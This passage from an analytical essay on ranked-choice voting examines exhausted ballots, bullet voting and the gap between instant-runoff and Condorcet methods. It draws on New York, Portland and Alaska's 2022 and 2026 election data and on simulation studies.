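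In the final round of the mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316, a margin of 7,197. Another 140,202 ballots were exhausted because they ranked neither finalist. The effect of these missing rankings depends on how those ballots would have split. Garcia would have needed about 52.6 percent of them to win, but if they had split the same way as the ballots that did rank a finalist, Adams would still have won.

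But the exhausted ballots didn't come evenly from all the candidates. Maya Wiley was the last to be eliminated, and 74,488 of her 254,728 ballots ranked neither finalist. Of the rest, 130,384 (72 percent) went to Garcia and 49,856 (28 percent) to Adams. If those 74,488 ballots had split the same way, Garcia would have gained about 33,000 votes on Adams, more than four times his margin. If the other exhausted ballots had split evenly, Garcia would have needed about 55 percent of Wiley's exhausted ballots to win.

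The study got the same result for New York's mayoral race when it filled in only ballots with unused spaces. Enough voters had stopped early by choice to produce that result, so the city's limit of five rankings wasn't responsible for it.

The weak point is the assumption that voters who stopped ranking had the same preferences as those who continued. A Wiley supporter who disliked Adams had a good reason to rank Garcia, but one who disliked both equally had no reason to rank either. Voters who left both off may therefore have cared less about the choice, or split more evenly, than those who ranked one of them. If they were indifferent, they had no missing preference to fill in. Graham-Squire and McCune similarly argue that when many voters care about only one or two candidates, no voting method can produce a winner whom most voters support. They still think advocates should stop promising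 that ranked-choice voting guarantees a majority.

In Portland, where each contest filled three seats, exhausted ballots often outnumbered the votes a losing candidate needed to win a seat. But no method of filling in the missing rankings gave any losing candidate more than about an 18 percent chance of winning. To win, a losing candidate would have needed many of the voters with exhausted ballots to prefer that candidate to all three winners.

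### How blanks bring the two methods closer together

Missing rankings also matter when choosing between instant runoff and a Condorcet method. A common argument for Condorcet methods is that they elect candidates closer to the middle of the electorate. McCune and colleagues tested how well this argument holds when voters leave candidates off their ballots.

McCune and colleagues used a large American survey to place simulated voters on a left-right line in every state and the District of Columbia. For each election, they picked three or four voters at random to be the candidates, and everyone else preferred whoever stood closest. They ran 100,000 elections per state for each version of the model. In one version, all voters ranked every candidate. In another, voters left off candidates who were too far away, which in four-candidate elections meant more than about a quarter of the line's length.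 They chose that distance so that about a third of voters would mark only one candidate, as in real American elections.

The biggest change came in four-candidate elections with voters clustered on the left and right. The figures are the winner's average distance from the middle voter, on a line one unit long.

| Model | Instant runoff | Condorcet method | How much farther away the instant-runoff winner is |
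| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone ranks all four | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave off distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Voters also stay home or misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

Almost all of the convergence in the second row happens because the Condorcet winner moves away from the middle, ending up nearly as far out as the instant-runoff winner. The instant-runoff winner moves outward only slightly.

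The 100-voter electorate from earlier sections shows how this can happen. With full ballots, B is the Condorcet winner, mainly because C's 36 supporters all prefer B to A. If 13 of them mark only C, A beats B by 44 to 43. A already beats C, so A becomes the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff elects A in both cases. Centrists depend largely on second choices in a Condorcet count, and the voters furthest from the centre may not mark them.

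This effect depends on which voters leave rankings blank. When McCune and colleagues shortened ballots at random in their model of Michigan, the winners under the two methods didn't become nearly as similar. Random blanks remove some support from the candidates on either side as well as from the centrist.

Real ballots already contain many blank rankings, which may help explain why the two methods agree on them so often. Of the 1,171 elections that Dickerson and colleagues studied, 1,158 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate about 95 percent of the time, in all but 59 elections. In the American collection, it failed to do so in only two of 181. Because these figures come from ballots as cast, they don't measure how often the methods would agree if everyone ranked every candidate. The simulations suggest they would agree less often.

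In one version of the Michigan model with four candidates, instant runoff and the Condorcet method chose different winners in about 35 percent of elections, even though their winners were, on average, similarly far from the middle. Instant runoff more often chose candidates who were centrist or slightly to the left, while the Condorcet method more often chose candidates slightly to the right.

The models' rate of bullet voting also comes from instant-runoff elections. If voters ranked more candidates under a Condorcet method, the gap between the methods would widen again. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect that. They think ballots might even become shorter, because candidates who expect to lose to a centrist would have a reason to ask their supporters to rank only one candidate.

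## How many voters rank only one candidate, and why

About a third of American voters who get a ranked ballot rank only one candidate, so McCune and colleagues used roughly that rate in their simulations. Otis and Zawora calculated for FairVote that the median rate in contests up to 2021 was 32 percent.

The share of voters who rank only one candidate varies widely between contests, and between supporters of different candidates in the same contest. FairVote's other figure, nearly nine in ten voters ranking a second choice for mayor, comes from races with several candidates, where a second choice is more likely to matter. The share ranking a second choice can be much lower, as it was in Alaska's elections of November 3, 2026. *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) gives FairVote's account of those elections, based on official results and the state's cast vote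 record, the anonymous file of how each ballot was marked. The 2022 figures below come from adding up the ballot counts given earlier.

| Contest | Whose supporters | Ranked only one candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US House, August 2022 | Everyone | 30% |
| | Begich (Republican) | 21% |
| | Peltola (Democrat) | 31% |
| | Palin (Republican) | 36% |
| Governor, November 2026 | Everyone | About 54% |
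| | Kreiss-Tomkins (Democrat) | 75% |
| | The Republicans | Under 33% |
| US House, November 2026 | Minor candidates and write-ins | 43% |
| US Senate, November 2026 | Two minor candidates | 38% |

### A governor's race that needed no second choices

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the only Democrat running for governor, won with 51.0 percent of first choices against three Republicans, Bernadette Wilson, Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor. Because he had a majority in the first round, officials had no reason to look at second choices. A Condorcet method would also have elected him, since a candidate with more than half the first choices beats every rival one-on-one. The 75 percent of his supporters who ranked only him therefore lost nothing by doing so under either method.

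The race looked closer two days after the election. Alaska News' *Ranked choices would put Kreiss-Tomkins over 50% as counting continues* (2026) reported that Kreiss-Tomkins had 49 percent of first choices and the three Republicans had 50.7 percent combined. But about a third of Taylor's supporters had ranked no one else. Once Taylor was eliminated and those ballots stopped counting, Kreiss-Tomkins would have had about 50.8 percent of the remaining votes. Based on the rankings, he would have had about 55 percent in a final round against Wilson.

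If every Republican ballot had counted for Wilson, she would have been slightly ahead at that point. But Huang reports that about 7 percent of Bronson's and Taylor's supporters ranked Kreiss-Tomkins above her, so missing rankings only partly explain why she trailed. Ballots counted later gave Kreiss-Tomkins a majority, so the missing rankings did not change the outcome.

### The US House race and its missing rankings

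The US House race did go to a ranked count. Nick Begich, the incumbent, had 47.5 percent of first choices, and Bill Hill, an independent, had 41.7 percent. Bohrer (2026), in *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat*, explains that the state Democratic Party had endorsed Hill, although the ballot also included a Democrat, Eric Hafner, who was in federal prison for threatening judges, police officers and others. Hafner got nearly 8 percent, and Jim McDermott, a Libertarian, got less than 3 percent. Begich beat Hill in the final round by 51.35 percent to 48.65.

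Exhausted ballots outnumbered the winning margin by almost two to one. According to Huang, 45 percent of Hafner's ballots moved to Hill and 6 percent to Begich, while 49 percent reached neither. Of McDermott's ballots, 34 percent ended up with Hill, 29 percent with Begich, and 37 percent with neither. For every 1,000 first-round votes, about 48 ballots were exhausted before the final round, which Begich won by about 26 votes.

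Ballot counts from a few days earlier show where they came from. Hanson ran the cast vote record through tabulation software for Newsweek before the state had finished counting (*The Alaska Race That’s Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*).

| Going out | Ballots | To Begich | To Hill | To another candidate | Stopped counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write-ins | 429 | 39 | 85 | 56 | 249 |
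| McDermott | 7,460 | 2,024 | 2,061 | 916 | 2,459 |
| Hafner | 22,737 | 1,570 | 10,270 | – | 10,897 |

Begich finished 7,998 votes ahead in this unofficial count. Another 444 ballots had been inactive from the start, bringing the total to 14,049. More than three quarters of those had last counted for Hafner.

Hill would have needed 86.7 percent of Hafner's 10,897 exhausted ballots to overtake Begich using those ballots alone. Hill received the same share, 86.7 percent, of the Hafner ballots that did reach a finalist. By Hanson's figures, Hill and Begich would have almost exactly tied if the exhausted ballots had split in that proportion.

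Begich's official margin was a little narrower, so Hill would probably have won if the Hafner voters whose ballots were exhausted had the same preferences as those whose ballots reached a finalist. With Huang's percentages, Hill would have needed about 84 percent of the exhausted Hafner ballots, and he received about 88 percent of those that reached a finalist.

That is far from certain. Hill's campaign handed out stickers and yard signs calling Hafner a "fake 'Democrat'", and Bohrer reports that an undisclosed source sent voters text messages supporting Hafner. The biography he submitted for the state's election materials didn't mention prison. Voters with different preferences could have cast the same ballot. Someone who picked the only candidate labelled a Democrat, and knew little else about the race, may well have preferred Hill to Begich, while someone who knew about Hill and still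 chose Hafner may have wanted neither finalist.

A Condorcet method wouldn't have helped Hill. The final round of an instant runoff compares the two finalists one-on-one, so a Condorcet count would have produced the same margin between him and Begich and left out the same voters.

A much larger number of exhausted ballots can matter less. In a state legislative race described in Love's *Some State Election Results Still Uncertain* (2026), Doug Massie beat Representative Kevin McCabe, a fellow Republican, by 3,195 votes to 3,192. Alaska Beacon's *Recount confirms Massie defeats McCabe in Alaska House District 30* (2026) reports that a recount left the margin at three. Of the 2,465 ballots for Sandra Loomis, the Democrat who came third, 502 went to Massie, 173 went to McCabe, and the other 1,790 went to neither.

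That is almost 600 exhausted ballots per vote of the margin, and McCabe would have needed only 897 of them to win. But about three quarters of the Loomis voters who chose between the two Republicans picked Massie. If the other Loomis voters had split the same way, Massie would have won by about 875 votes instead of three. The missing rankings probably made a clear result look like a near tie here, but they may have changed the winner in the US House race.

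The 502 Loomis voters who also ranked Massie benefited from doing so. If four of them had stopped after Loomis, McCabe would have kept his seat.

In neighboring District 29, Garret Nelson beat Steve Menard by four votes. Love reports that when Kimberly Slone, the last candidate eliminated, went out of the count, 220 of her ballots transferred to Menard and 218 to Nelson, while some others ranked neither. Because the transfers split so evenly, there is no good way to guess whom the voters who ranked neither would have chosen.

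### Front-runners and the candidates around them

The simplest explanation for Kreiss-Tomkins's 75 percent is that his supporters expected him to reach the final round. Otis and Zawora tested this idea on 196 American contests with at least three candidates. They had no consistent record of whom voters expected to win, so they used the actual winner instead. In 73 percent of the contests, the winner's supporters were more likely than other voters to rank only one candidate.

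The gap in bullet voting also widened with the winner's first-round lead, by about 3.5 points on average for each additional 10 points of margin. The bullet votes can't explain the wins, because ranking only one candidate doesn't help that candidate under instant runoff.

Otis and Zawora also followed four California mayors from their first ranked-choice win to their re-election. Each needed several rounds of counting to win the first time and won a first-round majority the second time. In three of the four cases, the mayor's supporters used fewer rankings on average in the second election. But some of the later races had far fewer candidates, so it is fairer to compare each mayor's supporters with all the voters in the same election.

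| Mayor | First win: mayor's supporters | First win: all voters | Re-election: mayor's supporters | Re-election: all voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee, San Francisco | 2.45 | 2.57 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Cutter, San Leandro | 2.22 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| Schaaf, Oakland | 2.68 | 2.59 | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| Arreguin, Berkeley | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.22 | 2.42 |

The comparison somewhat strengthens the evidence. Schaaf's and Arreguin's supporters went from ranking slightly more candidates than average to ranking about 0.2 fewer, and Lee's supporters, already below average, dropped further below it. Cutter's supporters ranked about as many candidates as other voters both times. In Berkeley, the average number of candidates ranked rose among all voters, even though the field had shrunk from eight candidates to four, but it fell among Arreguin's supporters.

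Still, an effect of this size can't explain the gap in the governor's race. Kreiss-Tomkins led Wilson by about 20 points on first choices. Otis and Zawora estimate that a lead like that goes with a gap about 7 points wider than in a tied race. The actual gap between his supporters and the Republicans' was more than 40 points.

His supporters also had no other Democrat to rank. *Democratic withdrawals leave some Alaskans questioning the point of ranked choice voting* (Ruskin, 2026) reported in September that two Democrats had left statewide races, even though ranking was supposed to remove the danger of splitting the vote. When a party's candidates withdraw in favor of one another, the party doesn't have to rely on second choices, but its supporters have less reason to mark any.

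Yet Mary Peltola was the only Democrat in August 2022, and she led on first choices too. Only 31 percent of her supporters ranked no one else. They had a strong opinion about her opponents, and of those who ranked a second candidate, 91 percent chose Begich over Palin. Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters may have cared much less which of three Republicans came second. They may also have been more confident of winning. The ballots fit both explanations, and two elections aren't enough to tell them apart.

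Bullet voting by supporters of minor candidates is harder to explain with the front-runner theory. In the 2026 US House race, 43 percent of those who put Hafner, McDermott or a write-in first ranked nobody else, though they could hardly have expected their favourite to reach the final round. If voters weigh the effort of another ranking against its likely effect, these voters should have been the most eager to mark a second choice.

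### What parties and candidates tell their voters

In September, *A lot of Alaskans are 'bullet voters.'* (Ruskin and Early, 2026) reported that few Alaskans used their rankings and that this could hurt Republicans in the governor's race. Governor Mike Dunleavy and Begich then urged Republicans to "rank the red", and Taylor and Bronson made a video with the slogan "1-2-3, not JKT", using their opponent's initials. More than 67 percent of voters who ranked a Republican first also marked a second choice.

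Huang calls this messaging "particularly effective". It may have been, but FairVote has an interest in showing that voters will rank more candidates if asked, and nobody knows how many Republicans would have done so anyway, with three candidates from their own party to choose from. In the partial ballot file that Alaska News analysed, about a third of Taylor's supporters ranked no one else, although Taylor was one of the people asking them to rank more candidates.

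The effect of advice to rank fewer candidates is easier to see in the data, though it is hard to separate from existing differences between voters. Donald Trump reportedly told Palin's supporters in 2022 to rank only one candidate, and 36 percent did, compared with 21 percent of Begich's. But people who chose Palin over a more conventional Republican may have liked the alternatives less to begin with.

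Otis and Zawora give a similar example from Maine. Representative Bruce Poliquin, a critic of ranked-choice voting, narrowly lost his seat to Jared Golden in 2018. Poliquin's supporters ranked 1.8 of the four candidates on average, and Golden's ranked 2.4. Both men were front-runners, so that status alone can't explain the difference. Supporters of two other critics, Don Perata in Oakland and Mark Andrew in Minneapolis, used 6 and 8 percent fewer rankings than the average voter. All three candidates reached the final round, so their supporters' lower choices would never have counted.

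Australia is a better test because the same party has changed its advice to voters. Queensland let voters rank as few candidates as they liked from 1992 until 2016, and in 2001 the state's Labor Party campaigned on the slogan "Just Vote 1". Australian parties commonly give voters cards showing how to fill in the ballot. Otis and Zawora summarise research by the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, who found that 72 percent of Labor voters marked only one candidate in elections where the party's material recommended it. The rate fell sharply when Labor recommended further rankings.

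Temperament is unlikely to explain a change that large among one party's voters. Labor's voters needn't have worked out the strategy themselves, because the party had done it for them. Advising supporters to bullet vote may do a large party little harm if its candidates usually reach the final round. Under instant runoff, a bullet vote can't help the candidate it names, but the party may gain if its opponents' supporters also bullet vote, because the smaller opposing parties depend on preferences from one another's voters.

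This is the most worrying evidence about short ballots for Condorcet methods. The plans described in earlier sections needed thousands of people to leave off a second choice together, which sounds implausible for voters acting alone, but Labor got nearly three quarters of its supporters to follow a printed instruction. In the 100-voter electorate, however, electing A under minimax by margins took 41 of A's 44 supporters, or 93 percent, a much larger share than Labor achieved.

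### Indifference, mistakes and strategy

According to Huang, bullet voters in Alaska say they rank only one candidate because they like only that candidate. This finding comes from polling published by Alaskans for Better Elections, a group that defends the state's voting system. The answer doesn't show that these voters are indifferent between the other candidates, since a voter can dislike three candidates and still find one of them much worse than the other two. Loomis's supporters could choose between two Republicans, and Massie was the clear favourite among those who did.

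A survey would also have to ask whom the voter would choose if only the remaining candidates were running. Otherwise, a voter who answers "I only like one" could be indifferent among the others or could have a preference they saw no point in recording. This distinction matters in the US House race because it probably determines whether Hill was the candidate most voters wanted.

Obvious confusion is rare, though critics of ranked ballots often blame it. Of the 282,698 ballots in the file Hanson used, 194 dropped out in the first round because the voter had given two candidates the same ranking and another 250 because of skipped rankings, a total of 0.16 percent. The rules are fairly strict. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026), a ballot stops counting when it reaches two skipped rankings in a row or a tie.

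Supporters of the system point to other evidence. A 2024 survey cited by Huang found that 84 percent of Alaska voters called ranked-choice voting simple. Juli Lucky of Alaskans for Better Elections told Democracy Docket that people "understand how to rank 1, 2, 3, 4" (Hutzler, 2026, *Alaskans 'not confused at all' about ranked-choice voting, election advocate says*). But voters can know how to mark a ballot without knowing how the rankings are counted. Someone who ranks only one candidate because they wrongly believe a second choice will count against the first still casts a valid ballot.

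The US Senate race provided a rough test of another kind of mistake. Senator Dan S. Sullivan's opponents included a Daniel J. Sullivan, and voters who confused the two might have ranked only Daniel J., thinking they had voted for the senator. If this was common, Daniel J. Sullivan's ballots should have exhausted unusually often. In FairVote's unofficial tally, 43 percent of them reached neither Peltola nor the senator, compared with 41 percent for Gerald Heikes, another minor candidate, whose name is nothing like the senator's. The two-point difference suggests that such confusion was not widespread, although the two men's supporters may have differed in other ways. Daniel J. Sullivan's supporters preferred Peltola to the senator by 34 percent to 23, while Heikes's preferred the senator by 41 to 18.

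Strategy explains very little of this. Under instant runoff, a shorter ballot can help a voter only if at least three candidates remain after the voter's favourite is eliminated. Neither Kreiss-Tomkins's nor Hafner's bullet voters could have gained from one, whatever they believed at the time. Kreiss-Tomkins was never eliminated, so his voters' lower rankings were never counted. Hafner was eliminated last, when only Begich and Hill remained, so his supporters couldn't have gained by hiding a preference between them.

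This also weakens the critics' argument based on Bucklin voting in Cleveland, where 72 percent of voters reportedly marked only a first choice for mayor in 1921. A slightly higher share of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters ranked only him, under a method in which a second choice can't hurt the first. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cleveland's covers all voters rather than one candidate's supporters, but bullet voting can clearly be common without a strategic reason for it.

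These rates are also hard to apply to a Condorcet count, which would give some voters a reason to rank more candidates and others a reason to rank fewer. Many voters already leave rankings blank in instant-runoff elections, where doing so has almost no strategic benefit.

### Who bullet votes, and who doesn't vote at all

Cast vote records don't identify voters, so they can't show directly whether older, poorer or less educated people rank fewer candidates. Researchers can compare neighbourhoods instead, but in a precinct with many older residents and many bullet votes, younger residents may have cast those votes. Candidate preferences also complicate the comparison, because a group that mostly supports a front-runner will tend to rank fewer candidates for that reason alone.

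Alaska's file also leaves out ballots that were counted by hand rather than scanned, which Alaska News says include Election Day ballots from many rural precincts. The early file for the governor's race contained 204,400 of the 215,776 ballots counted by then. The missing 5 percent are too few to change a statewide rate much, but a comparison between urban and rural voters would leave out many rural voters.

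Deliberate abstention is even harder to study, because a person who stays home leaves no ballot. But in 2026, an Alaskan who wanted to abstain from the US House race for tactical reasons did not have to stay home. Leaving that race blank would have had the same effect on it, and the voter could still have voted for governor and senator and on whether to keep ranked-choice voting.

Hardly anyone appears to have abstained on purpose. In Hanson's file, 2,177 ballots (0.8 percent) ranked nobody for the House, and some of those voters presumably didn't know or care about the race. Turnout was the highest Alaska has recorded in a midterm election. A few people may have stayed home deliberately, but there is no sign of the thousands it would have taken to change the result in August 2022.
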